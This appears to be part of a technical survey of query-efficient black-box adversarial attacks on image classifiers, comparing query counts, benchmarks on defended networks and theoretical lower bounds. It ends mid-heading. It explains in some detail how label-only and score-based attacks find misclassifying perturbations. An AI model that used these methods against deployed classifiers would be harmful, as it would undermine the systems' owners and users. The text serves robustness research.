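An attacker's best adversarial example does not improve while he estimates a gradient. Maho and colleagues plotted distortion against queries and found long flat stretches in the curves of HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA. They note that the original papers plotted distortion against steps, which hid these stretches. Two other attacks from 2020 use no queries to estimate gradients.

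RayS, by Chen and Gu, works with an l-infinity bound and searches only directions in which every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down. These lead to the corners of the allowed box, where Square Attack also searches. The attacker starts with the direction that raises every value and finds the smallest radius at which the label changes. He then flips the direction's signs over the whole picture, over each half, over each quarter and so on, much as in SignHunter. After each flip, he makes a query at the smallest radius found so far. If the label is still correct, he undoes the flip. If it is wrong, he keeps the flip and searches for the new, smaller radius. The attack succeeds when the radius is no larger than epsilon.

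*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested RayS on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with DenseNet-121 as the target and an epsilon of 0.03, or about 8 grey levels. The untargeted attack succeeded on 47.9% of the pictures within 500 queries, 67.6% within 1,000 and 93.4% within 5,000, so the median query count, counting failures, is a little above 500. Within 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 19.2% and Sign-OPT on 7.8%. There is a similar gap between score-based attacks that estimate gradients and those that search the corners.

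SurFree, the attack by Maho and colleagues, works with l2 distance. The attacker draws a random direction perpendicular to the line from the original to his current boundary picture, and searches the plane that the line and this direction span. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, the point on it closest to the original lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current picture. He therefore needs to search only that circle, where every other point is closer to the original than the current picture is.

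A point on the circle at an angle of θ from the line is at distance d · cos θ, where d is the current distance. The distance shrinks by 13% at 30° and by 1.5% at 10°. The attacker tries 30° one way and then the other, does the same with 20° and 10°, and stops at the first misclassified picture. A binary search of at most ten steps then finds the best angle. If all six tries fail, the attacker draws a new direction and starts with slightly smaller angles.

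The attack draws its random directions from wave patterns in 8 × 8 pixel blocks, using the same transform as JPEG compression, and makes them stronger where the picture has more detail. On ImageNet, this choice alone cut the mean distance after 1,000 queries from 17.20 with random pixel directions to 10.22.

Maho and colleagues compared the attacks on 350 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-18 as the target. Every attack started from the same misclassified picture, since a closer one would have given an attack an unfair advantage. These are the shares of pictures brought within a given l2 distance:

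| Attack | Within 10: 500 queries | Within 10: 2,000 queries | Within 5: 500 queries | Within 5: 1,000 queries | Within 5: 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13% | 40% | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| GeoDA | 25% | 70% | 14% | 21% | 39% |
| QEBA | 32% | 69% | 17% | 30% | 47% |
| SurFree | 44% | 73% | 23% | 31% | 50% |

SurFree's median query count is about 2,000 for an l2 bound of 5. For a bound of 10, it is between 500 and 1,000, since the attack brought 57% of the images within that bound after 1,000 queries. For a bound of 30, it is below 500, since 90% of the images met that bound after 500 queries.

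SurFree's advantage is limited to small query budgets. QEBA overtook it at around 3,750 queries, and after 10,000 QEBA's mean distance was 2.09, against 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJump and 4.63 for GeoDA. QEBA's gradient estimates do help an attacker who can make enough queries.

### Label-only attacks in 2026

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, May 2026) moves the boundary search into the compressed space of an autoencoder, the kind of network that AutoZOOM used to shape its perturbations. The attack estimates the boundary's direction from labels, as HopSkipJump does, then searches along a semicircle like SurFree's.

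Rebuilding a picture blurs it, and the blur would count as part of the change. The attacker therefore rebuilds both the altered and the unaltered version, and adds only their difference to the original:

x_final = x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀)

G is the autoencoder's decoder, z₀ is the compressed original, and z is the altered version. The blur that both versions share cancels out.

On 200 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50 as the target, the untargeted attacks reached these median l2 distances. CGBA is the 2023 attack from which Khine and colleagues took the semicircle search:

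| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 34.9 | 15.6 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| HopSkipJump | 23.9 | 11.0 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| CGBA | 19.9 | 14.9 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| Latent chords | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

With an l2 bound of 5, the chord attack needs a median of fewer than 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT need between 5,000 and 10,000, and CGBA needs more than 10,000. The chord attack's advantage depends on the network. On VGG-16 and a vision transformer, the chord attack and at least one older attack both reached the bound within 1,000 to 2,500 queries. After 10,000 queries on the transformer, CGBA's average change was smaller than the chord attack's (1.7 against 3.1).

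Khine and colleagues put more weight on measures of visual similarity, on which their attack does better. One such measure is SSIM, where 1 means identical. They report that when a picture must score at least 0.75, their targeted attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time, while HopSkipJump and CGBA fail entirely. They say the attack needs 2,000 to 5,000 queries to produce convincing pictures. The targeted attack still needs many queries to reach a small l2 distance. After 10,000 queries, its median distance was above 5 on all four ImageNet networks, and on ResNet-50 it was 11.2.

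The chord attack also relies on more than labels. Its autoencoder is pretrained on ImageNet. In targeted attacks, the compressed starting picture is sometimes not classified as the target class, and the attacker then corrects it by gradient descent on a classification loss, which requires gradients that a label-only target does not supply.

GuidedRay, from September 2026, addresses how to start a targeted attack with an l-infinity bound. RayS starts by raising every pixel value, which rarely leads towards one chosen class out of 1,000. Yuan and colleagues tested other starting directions on DenseNet-121. They took the sign of the difference between the original and another picture, then checked 200 distances along that direction. The direction reached the target class 10.1% of the time when the other picture was of that class, and 0.5% of the time when it was of some other class.

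GuidedRay takes a reference picture of the target class and rotates it, crops it, shifts its colours or adds noise. Each variant gives a new direction, which the attacker tests with one query. Varied directions help because similar ones tend to fail together. Once a test returns the target label, the attacker shortens the distance with RayS's block flips.

The table shows the share of 1,000 targeted ImageNet attacks that succeeded on DenseNet-121 with an epsilon of 0.2:

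| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sign-OPT | 1.4% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| GuidedRay, one reference | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| GuidedRay, 30 references | 36.2% | 50.9% | 71.3% | 77.4% |

An epsilon of 0.2 allows changes of 51 grey levels, four times the bound in the label-only NES test, so these results do not show a fall from 2.7 million queries to a few thousand. They also count only successful attacks. Yuan and colleagues report a median of 645 queries for GuidedRay with one reference, but only over the 40.2% of attacks that succeeded. The median over all attacks is above 5,000.

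Using more reference pictures helped the most. With 30 of them, half the attacks succeeded within 1,000 queries. An attacker can collect such pictures for common classes without querying the target, but must know that it classifies them correctly.

On CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of images within 5,000 queries. Against two adversarially trained versions of the network, it succeeded on only 5.7%, and no other attack in the test exceeded 1.3%. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, GuidedRay hardly differed from RayS, its 2020 predecessor, at any budget (93.9% against 93.4% at 5,000 queries).

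Yuan and colleagues left out label-only attacks that use surrogate models. SQBA is one such attack, and Prior-OPT is another, which adds a surrogate's gradients to OPT's search method. Surrogates therefore also save queries when the target returns only labels.

Some of the attacks from 2020 remain standard tests. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Its label-only tests use RayS, which it calls "a standard benchmark", SurFree, for its strong results with few queries, and a newer attack called ADBA. ADBA compares directions by estimating where the boundary lies instead of locating it exactly.

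On one of the ballot classifiers, a transformer, ADBA and RayS reduced robustness to 49.4% and 49.8% with an epsilon of 16 grey levels. Square Attack, which uses the classifier's scores, reduced it to 50.0%. SurFree did not fool the transformer, but it had a tighter l2 limit of 2. Changing every value of a 40 × 50 ballot image by 16 grey levels gives an l2 distance of 2.8.

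## How large the fall is when like is compared with like

Query counts are usually said to have fallen by three orders of magnitude in about two years. In 2017, ZOO could use up to 384,000 queries on one untargeted attack, and in 2019 Square Attack averaged 197. The ratio is about 1,950, but it compares a cap with an average. Tu and colleagues measured ZOO's average as 271,628 queries, which lowers the ratio to about 1,380.

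The two attacks also had different tasks. ZOO looks for a small l2 change, and the untargeted examples in its tests differed from the originals by an average of 1.20. Square Attack stops at the first success inside an l-infinity box. With an epsilon of 0.05, the corners of that box are up to 26 from the original in l2 distance, more than 20 times as far. Andriushchenko and colleagues left ZOO and AutoZOOM out of their comparison because attacks that minimize the change need many more queries than attacks that work within a fixed bound. The ratio of 1,380 therefore reflects both a better search and an easier task.

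### The attacks in order of date

In the standard task from Square Attack's tests, the attacker sees Inception-v3's scores and has 10,000 queries per picture to make an untargeted attack within an l-infinity bound of 0.05. The last column of this table lists how each test differs from that task. The means cover only successful runs, while the medians for label-only attacks cover every picture.

| Year | Attack | Access | Norm and bound | Goal | Target | Cap | Failure rate | Queries | Departs from the standard task in |
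|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ZOO | Scores | l2, minimized | Untargeted | Inception-v3 | 384,000 | 11.1% | Not reported | Norm, cap |
| 2017 | ZOO | Scores | l2, minimized | Targeted | Inception-v3 | 5,120,000 | 24% | Mean 2,226,405 | Norm, goal, cap |
| 2017 | NES | Scores | l-infinity, 0.05 | Targeted | Inception-v3 | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | Mean 24,780 | Goal, cap |
| 2017 | NES | Scores | l-infinity, 0.05 | Untargeted | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 22.2% | Mean 1,735 | Nothing |
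| 2018 | AutoZOOM | Scores | l2, minimized | Targeted | Inception-v3 | 200,000 | 0% | Mean 14,229 | Norm, goal, cap |
| 2018 | Bandits | Scores | l-infinity, 0.05 | Untargeted | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 3.4% | Mean 957, median 218 | Nothing |
| 2019 | Parsimonious | Scores | l-infinity, 0.05 | Untargeted | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 1.5% | Mean 722, median 237 | Nothing |
| 2019 | SignHunter | Scores | l-infinity, 0.05 | Untargeted | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 1.0% | Mean 471, median 95 | Nothing |
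| 2019 | Square Attack | Scores | l-infinity, 0.05 | Untargeted | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 0.3% | Mean 197, median 24 | Nothing |
| 2019 | Square Attack | Scores | l2, 5 | Untargeted | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 7.1% | Mean 1,100, median 385 | Norm |
| 2019 | Sign-OPT | Label | l2, 3 | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | 160,000 | 10% | Median under 30,000 | Access, norm, target, cap |
| 2020 | RayS | Label | l-infinity, 0.03 | Untargeted | DenseNet-121 | 5,000 | 6.6% | Median just over 500 | Access, bound, target, cap |
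| 2022 | GFCS | Scores, one surrogate | l2, 16.4 | Untargeted | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 1.4% | Median 18 | Access, norm |
| 2022 | BASES | Scores, 20 surrogates | l-infinity, 0.063 | Targeted | DenseNet-121 | 50 | 0.6% | Mean 1.8 | Access, bound, goal, target, cap |
| 2026 | Latent chords | Label | l2, 5 | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | Under 50% | Median under 1,000 | Access, norm, target, cap |

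Only five of these rows share a task. Across them, the mean number of queries fell from 1,735 to 197, a factor of about 9. The two lowest counts in the table come from GFCS and BASES, which both used surrogate models and allowed larger perturbations. GFCS had an l2 bound more than three times that of Square Attack's l2 test, and BASES used a larger epsilon than the standard one.

### Averages that leave out the failures

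Averages over successful runs flatter the older attacks, which fail more often. Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected for this by recomputing their l2 results on the pictures that Bandits, SimBA-DCT and Square Attack had all solved. These are the mean query counts before and after:

| Network | SimBA-DCT, own successes | Square Attack, own successes | SimBA-DCT, shared pictures | Square Attack, shared pictures |
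|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 651 | 1,100 | 647 | 352 |
| ResNet-50 | 582 | 616 | 563 | 287 |
| VGG-16 | 452 | 377 | 421 | 217 |

On two of the three networks, SimBA-DCT seems to need fewer queries when each attack is averaged over the pictures it solved, but it needs almost twice as many when the attacks are compared on the same pictures. Its own average hardly changes, because the other attacks also solved nearly every picture it solved.

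The pictures that both attacks fool are the easy ones, though, so comparing only those leaves out the cases where the newer attack improves most. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries includes them. On Inception-v3, SimBA-DCT then averages about 3,970 queries and Square Attack about 1,730, a ratio of 2.3 instead of 1.8.

The same adjustment makes the fall on the standard task larger. NES failed on 22.2% of the pictures, so its average rises from 1,735 queries to about 3,570, while Square Attack's rises only from 197 to about 226. The fall becomes a factor of about 16 instead of 9, although the two attacks were tested on different sets of pictures in different papers. Changes of task therefore exaggerate the fall, while averaging only over successes understates it.

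### Falls measured under one protocol

A comparison is most reliable when the same researchers run both attacks on the same pictures and network, with the same bound and goal. These are the falls that such tests found:

| Access | Older attack | Newer attack | Task | Fall in queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | ZOO (2017) | AutoZOOM (2018) | l2 minimized, targeted, Inception-v3 | 156× (mean) |
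| Scores | NES (2017) | Bandits (2018) | l-infinity 0.05, untargeted, Inception-v3 | 2.5× (mean, pictures NES solved) |
| Scores | Bandits (2018) | Square Attack (2019) | l-infinity 0.05, untargeted, Inception-v3 | 4.9× (mean), 9× (median) |
| Scores | Bandits (2018) | Square Attack (2019) | l2 5, untargeted, Inception-v3 | 1.3× (mean, failures at the cap) |
| Scores and surrogate | P-RGF (2019) | GFCS (2022) | l2 16.4, untargeted, Inception-v3 | 16× (median) |
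| Scores and surrogates | TREMBA (2019) | BASES (2022) | l-infinity 0.063, targeted, three networks | 31× to 56× (mean) |
| Label | Boundary Attack (2018) | Sign-OPT (2019) | l2 3, untargeted, ResNet-50 | More than 5× (median) |
| Label | HopSkipJump (2019) | Latent chords (2026) | l2 5, untargeted, ResNet-50 | More than 5× (median) |

The fall from ZOO to AutoZOOM is by far the largest. ZOO failed on 24% of the pictures after as many as 5.12 million queries each. Counting each failure as 5.12 million queries raises ZOO's average to about 2.9 million, and the fall to a factor of about 205.

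That factor is for large pictures, however. In the same paper, AutoZOOM cut the mean from 13,325 queries to 612 on MNIST and from 10,015 to 624 on CIFAR-10, factors of 22 and 16. The reductions were probably smaller because the search space was smaller. Both attacks searched 3,072 numbers on ImageNet but fewer than 200 on the small pictures. ZOO measures these numbers one at a time, so measuring them all together saves fewer queries when there are fewer of them.

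Bandits and Square Attack came out about 17 months apart, and how far the number of queries fell between them depends on the network. On Inception-v3 the mean fell by a factor of 4.9 and the median by a factor of 9. On ResNet-50 the factors are 10 and 12, and on VGG-16 they are 13 and 36. Progress is usually quoted on Inception-v3, which shows the smallest fall of the three.

The number of queries fell much less under the l2 bound. If each failed attack is counted as using the full query cap, Square Attack reduced the count relative to Bandits by a factor of 1.3 on Inception-v3, 2.3 on ResNet-50 and 3.3 on VGG-16.

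Targeted attacks within the l-infinity bound also improved modestly. NES needed a mean of 24,780 queries in 2017, and Square Attack needed 4,584 in 2019, a factor of about 5. The medians, 11,550 and 2,859, differ by a factor of 4. The two attacks were tested on different images, and Square Attack's query cap was a tenth of NES's, which could make its results look better. Bandits clearly beat NES on untargeted attacks but averaged 25,341 queries on targeted ones, no better than NES.

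The fairest available end-to-end comparison for untargeted l2 attacks is between ZOO's 271,628 queries and Square Attack's 1,100, a factor of about 250. Even this favors Square Attack, because its bound of 5 was about four times ZOO's average change. So the fall is roughly two orders of magnitude when the norm stays the same. Nearly all of it came in one step, when attackers stopped measuring pixels one at a time. AutoZOOM already averaged 1,695 queries on untargeted attacks in 2018. A third order of magnitude appears only when the attacker switches to an l-infinity bound and accepts any wrong class.

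Part of the measured fall also comes from tuning. Lord and colleagues cut P-RGF's median on Inception-v3 from 282 queries to 90 just by retuning it. GFCS is 16 times as efficient as the original version but only 5 times as efficient as the retuned one. Nobody seems to have retuned most of the older attacks in these tables, so their query counts may be higher than necessary.

### Networks trained to resist

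All of these counts are for undefended networks. On an adversarially trained network, many pictures may have no adversarial example within the bound, in which case no number of queries will find one. The usual measure for such networks is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) explain in *RobustBlack* that an attack can only give an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed on more pictures.

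Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a well-known adversarially trained MNIST network by Madry and colleagues, with an epsilon of 0.3. They ran Square Attack 50 times on each picture with 20,000 queries per run, or up to a million queries per picture. Robust accuracy was 88.25%, compared with 88.13% under the best white-box attack, so having the weights helped with only 0.12% of the pictures. A more efficient attack could break the vulnerable pictures with fewer queries, but it could break almost no others, unless the white-box attacks were also missing adversarial examples.

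That does happen. On another adversarially trained MNIST network, TRADES, the best white-box result had been 93.33%, and Square Attack lowered it to 92.58%.

The network by Madry and colleagues had trained only against l-infinity changes, and an l2 bound exposes it. The table gives its robust accuracy at an l2 bound of 2.5, where the black-box attacks had 10,000 queries each:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
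|---|---|
| SignHunter | 94.9% |
| SimBA | 75.8% |
| White-box gradient attack, 100 restarts | 36.0% |
| Bandits | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% |

Someone who tested this network with SignHunter alone would have concluded that it withstood 10,000 queries on nearly every picture. The l2 version of SignHunter searches only the corners of a small box that fits inside the l2 bound, and the adversarial examples were elsewhere. This matters for any claim stated in queries, because on the same network better attacks had almost nothing left to find under the l-infinity bound but broke nearly everything under the l2 bound.

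For ImageNet, Djilani and colleagues ran black-box attacks on 5,000 pictures with an epsilon of 4 grey levels, a much tighter bound than in most of the tests above. They compared the results with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that are mostly white-box but include Square Attack. The success rates on two adversarially trained networks were:

| Attack | Access | ResNet-50 | Swin-L, a large transformer |
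|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Weights | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | Label | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | Scores and surrogates | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | Scores and surrogates | 2.83% | 1.26% |

On ResNet-50, unlike on the MNIST network, the search is still a limit. For at least 28% of the pictures, AutoAttack found an adversarial example and Square Attack did not. A later black-box attack could close some of that gap.

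Surrogates became nearly useless against adversarially trained networks. On an undefended ResNet-50, under the same bound, BASES had succeeded on 81.08% of the images and TREMBA on 89.56%. Both used undefended surrogates, whose weak points adversarial training tends to remove. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES robust surrogates, its success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55% on Swin-L but fell from 81.08% to 17.94% on the undefended ResNet-50, so an attacker has to guess whether the target is defended.

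Doubling the query budget helped little. It raised the success rate of BASES on the robust ResNet-50 from 13.76% to 14.05%, and that of TREMBA from 32.67% to 37.79%. (These rates are much higher than those in the table, apparently because this test used a perturbation bound of 16 grey levels.) Djilani and colleagues call the effect negligible, which is fair for BASES but less so for TREMBA.

*RobustBlack* compares the attacks by success rate, not by queries per picture. Tariolle and Yger come closer to a query count because they report steps for Square Attack, which uses one query per step. They ran it on 50 pictures against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with an epsilon of 8 grey levels. The untargeted attack succeeded on about 18 pictures in fewer than 100 steps and on nine or ten in 100 to 5,000 steps. It failed on the other 22.

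The median over successful runs on the robust network must therefore be below 100 queries. On an undefended ResNet-50, the same form of the attack succeeded on 85% of the pictures with a median of 335. The robust network is still the harder target, because the attack failed on 44% of the pictures there and on only 15% with the ResNet-50, but the medians alone would suggest the opposite.

Tariolle and Yger regard the images on which the attack fails as having no adversarial examples within the bound. They don't confirm this with a white-box test, and the gap between Square Attack and AutoAttack in *RobustBlack* suggests that some of these images do have adversarial examples.

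### Whether the fall has slowed

*BlackboxBench* provides the broadest evidence on recent progress. It uses shared code to run 29 query-based attacks published between 2017 and 2023. Its ImageNet tests use 1,000 pictures, one from each class, and repeating them on five random samples gave nearly the same ranking of the attacks.

On undefended networks, the number of queries that score-based attacks need without surrogates has more or less stopped falling. *BlackboxBench* ranks Square Attack first among random-search attacks and SignHunter first among attacks that estimate gradients, and both date from 2019. In the 2026 tests by Tariolle and Yger, choosing a target class early brought weaker attacks closer to Square Attack's level but did not improve Square Attack in its usual form. Neither source rules out a better attack that it did not test. Still, Square Attack has stayed near the top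 for seven years, after a period when the query count fell quickly.

The remaining difficulty is mostly with hard pictures. In *BlackboxBench*, some pictures defeated every attack or took a very large number of queries, and these tended to lie far from the decision boundary. For most of the attacks, the average query count divided by the success rate was also higher on the newer networks, ConvNeXt-T and the transformer ViT-B/16, than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. A count measured on the older networks that dominate the tables above is therefore probably too low for a recent one.

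Attacks with surrogates kept improving for longer. According to *BlackboxBench*, most score-based attacks before 2022 improved either the query count or the success rate, and only the newer attacks that combine scores with surrogates improved both. The MCG attack does best overall, but P-RGF, from 2019, comes close, so some of the apparent progress after 2022 may come from giving more attackers a surrogate. On undefended ImageNet networks, BASES had already reduced the count to between one and three queries. The room for improvement is on robust or unfamiliar targets, where the success rate matters more than the count.

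Progress on label-only attacks has slowed unevenly. *BlackboxBench* shows steady gains from 2017 to 2022, and CISA, the best attack in all four of the benchmark's settings, uses a surrogate model. RayS, from 2020, is the best of the random-search attacks. GuidedRay hardly improved on it in 2026 for untargeted attacks within an l-infinity bound.

Under l2 bounds, the latent chord attack still achieved a large reduction in queries on ResNet-50 in 2026, but not on VGG-16 or a vision transformer. Query counts for targeted label-only attacks had more room to fall. The largest recent gain came from supplying GuidedRay with more pictures of the target class.

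## How low the number of queries can go

Progress on undefended networks has slowed, but only a proof could show that attackers have reached a limit. Researchers have proved several lower bounds on the number of queries, each for a particular kind of function, model or attacker.

### Floors that grow with the number of pixels

Score-based attacks are a form of derivative-free optimization. AutoZOOM relied on this field's result that the error left after T steps shrinks in proportion to √(d/T), where d is the number of values to search over. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) proved in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* that no method can do better in the worst case. They assumed that the function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) and that every reading of it contains random noise.

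An optimizer with access to gradients needs about 1/a² steps to come within a of a function's minimum value. With access only to function values, it needs about d/a² steps in d dimensions if it can query two points under the same noise at each step, and about d²/a² if it can query only one. An Inception-v3 image has 268,203 input values, so for a = 0.1, ignoring constants, the optimizer needs 100 steps with gradients, 27 million pairs of queries, or 7 trillion single queries.

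Square Attack's mean of 197 queries on Inception-v3 is consistent with these figures, because the bounds describe how the best method performs on the function that is hardest for it. Duchi and colleagues proved the bound for pairs using linear functions, where the only difficulty is finding the slope for every number. A trained network is one particular function, and its slopes follow patterns that an attacker can guess. The attacker also stops as soon as the margin drops below zero, when it may still be far from its minimum.

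Noise accounts for part of the difficulty too. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) proved that after T noisy readings the expected error is at least

c · √(dσ²/T)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and c is a constant. The bound holds even for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere and are among the easiest to minimize. But it is zero when σ is zero, and most classifiers return the same scores every time they receive the same picture.

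Jamieson and colleagues also studied an optimizer who learns only which of two points has the lower value. Square Attack uses its queries this way, checking only whether the margin has fallen. If each comparison is right with some fixed probability above one half, the worst-case error can fall no faster than exp(−cT/d), so the number of comparisons still has to grow in proportion to d.

Even without noise, the number of queries needed depends on d. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) shows that methods that use exact values and make no random choices need at least about d²/log d queries in the worst case to get within about 1/√d of the minimum. A method from 1996 needs about d² log² d, and an optimizer with gradients needs about d. Kerger credits the proof to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and has published a version of the lower bound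 for a computer to check.

For an Inception-v3 picture, d²/log d is almost 6 billion. But the proof is for an accuracy of 0.0000001/√d, about two parts in ten billion, and no attacker needs to minimize a classifier's margin that precisely.

### The best gradient estimate without prior knowledge

*Prior Convictions*, in which Ilyas and colleagues introduced the Bandits attack, contains a result closer to actual attacks. It concerns how well anyone can estimate a gradient from a limited number of queries. Each measured slope gives the attacker one equation, so 50 measurements give 50 equations in 268,203 unknowns, and infinitely many gradients satisfy them.

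The least-squares method picks the shortest gradient that fits the measurements. In the earlier example of two pixels, the true gradient is (3, 1). Measuring along (1, −1) gives a slope of 2, but the gradients (2, 0), (1, −1) and many others would give the same slope. The shortest is (1, −1), which has a cosine of 0.45 with the true gradient.

When there are far fewer measurements than unknowns, no estimator that fits the measurements exactly has a smaller expected error than least squares. Ilyas and colleagues also prove that NES gives nearly the same estimate when d is large enough, but their explicit bound on the difference is loose. For 50 directions on Inception-v3, at 90% confidence, the bound is 2.8 times the gradient's squared length, which is more than the two estimates could differ by. The estimates should still nearly agree in practice, because random directions in such a large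 space are almost at right angles to each other.

The result that made NES look impossible to improve on in 2018 assumes that the gradient could be any vector. Bandits beat NES by dropping that assumption. Suppose the gradient were exactly constant on tiles of 6 × 6 pixels. The attacker would then have about 7,450 unknowns, and 50 random measurements would give an estimate with a typical cosine of √(50/7,450), or 0.08, compared with 0.014 without the tiles. Least squares would still be the best method for the 7,450 unknowns, but the minimum number of queries would be lower. A surrogate's gradient lowers it further.

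Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, can recover a vector from few measurements if most of its entries are zero, but Ilyas and colleagues found no sign that loss gradients have this structure. The optimality result covers only methods that estimate gradients, so it does not apply to random search.

### How many bits an attacker needs

Another way to look for the minimum number of queries is to count the information in each answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit when yes and no are equally likely. A label from 1,000 classes can carry at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and a single probability with six decimal places can carry about 20.

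The number of bits an attacker needs depends on how rare adversarial examples are among the pictures he might send. Suppose that, given what he knows beforehand, every picture he could send has a chance of at most r of succeeding. After q answers of b bits each, there are at most 2^(bq) different pictures he could end up sending. Their combined chance of containing a success is at most 2^(bq) · r, so to be sure of succeeding he needs

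q ≥ log₂(1/r) / b

The table compares this floor with blind guessing, in which the attacker tries random proposals and learns nothing from the failures. If a share r of proposals succeeds, this takes 1/r queries on average.

| Share of proposals that succeed | Blind guessing | Floor with yes-or-no answers | Floor with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
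| 1 in 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 100 | 10 |

Guessing takes far more queries than the minimum because most answers give the attacker much less information than they could. If 1 proposal in 1,000 succeeds, the attacker can predict the answer to a random proposal almost perfectly, so a yes-or-no answer gives only 0.011 bits on average. Collecting ten bits at that rate takes about 870 queries, close to the number needed for blind guessing. Label-only attacks work at the decision boundary, where each answer gives nearly a full bit.

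*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves a similar theorem for attacks on language models, in which the attacker wants to learn a hidden property of the model. The number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks, even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier replies.

This argument sets a very low floor for image classifiers because r is often large. Random stripes alone gave Square Attack its median of 1 query on VGG-16, and BASES often succeeded with its first picture. Better priors raise r, so a floor calculated from r holds only for attackers who know no more than the calculation assumes. Exact scores weaken the argument further because a number with unlimited decimal places can carry any amount of information.

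An attacker can also measure r. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) does this by sending many random variants of a picture at once and using the answers to calculate a lower limit on the chance that a new variant will succeed. If 10,000 independent random proposals all fail, a defender can conclude with 95% confidence that r is below about 0.03%. This limit applies only to that way of drawing proposals, and an attacker who chooses his pictures differently may have a much larger r.

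### Floors from not knowing the training data

An attacker who knows the model exactly needs no queries, so any lower bound on the number of queries depends on what the attacker does not know. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) assume an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the task, the correct answers and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. The attacker sees only the labels that a two-class classifier outputs.

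After making the queries, the attacker must produce one rule for altering every possible input within an l2 bound. The attacker succeeds if the rule causes at least half the errors that a white-box attacker could cause. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker succeeds for 99% of training sets.

Głuch and Urbanke's main theorem counts rules the way the argument above counts pictures. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can choose among at most 2^q rules. If no single rule works on more than one in a million of the classifiers that the learning algorithm might produce, he needs about 20 queries. The more the decision boundary varies with the training set, the fewer of these classifiers any one rule works on, and the more queries he needs. They call this variation the entropy of the decision boundary.

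The theorem is applied to two learning algorithms. One is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The data lie on two parallel line segments in a plane, one for each class. With 2m training examples, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to m, because the boundary at each place depends only on nearby examples, so a query there reveals nothing about distant places. This theorem requires the attacker to reach a fixed share of the white-box error, and that share may be higher than half.

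The minimum number of queries depends on the learning algorithm as well as the data. A linear classifier trained on the same task has a straight line as its boundary. The attacker can find two points on the line by binary search, and these determine the rest, so the number of queries does not grow with the size of the training set.

The other algorithm is a small neural network that squares weighted sums of its inputs. It has to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, so Głuch and Urbanke expect about d² queries to be enough. They also argue that the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to d, but they prove this only for a simplified model in which the errors form a single cap on the sphere, turned in a random direction. They conjecture that the real network is at least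 as hard to attack as this model.

Another theorem relates the lower bound on queries to the classifier's accuracy. It assumes that no input is much more likely than average to be misclassified when the algorithm trains on a new random sample. If a white-box attacker can fool the classifier on half the inputs, the lower bound is at best log₂(0.5 / 3δ), where δ is the ordinary error rate. In an earlier experiment with the spheres in 500 dimensions, the network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, which gives a lower bound of 64 queries. An error rate of 1% gives 4 queries, and one of 20% gives no lower bound.

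These results don't cover trained image networks for a more basic reason, which is that adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Before making any queries, an attacker can adopt the rule of adding whatever change fools their own network. In the 2016 tests by Liu and colleagues, which allowed large changes, such a rule usually fooled a second network. A rule that works this well on most networks makes the probability in the main theorem close to 1, and its logarithm close to zero.

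The theorems also give the number of queries needed to learn a rule for all inputs, whereas attack papers report the number needed for one picture. Even against the nearest-neighbour classifier, an attacker changing a single input only has to explore the area around it, however large the training set is.

Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that adds randomness to any accurate classifier and at most doubles its error. It guarantees a number of queries proportional to s / (√d · t), where s is the distance between the classes, d is the number of dimensions and t is the size of the allowed change. In 268,203 dimensions, ignoring constants, it would guarantee 100 queries only for changes smaller than about s/52,000.

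### Making adversarial examples hard to find

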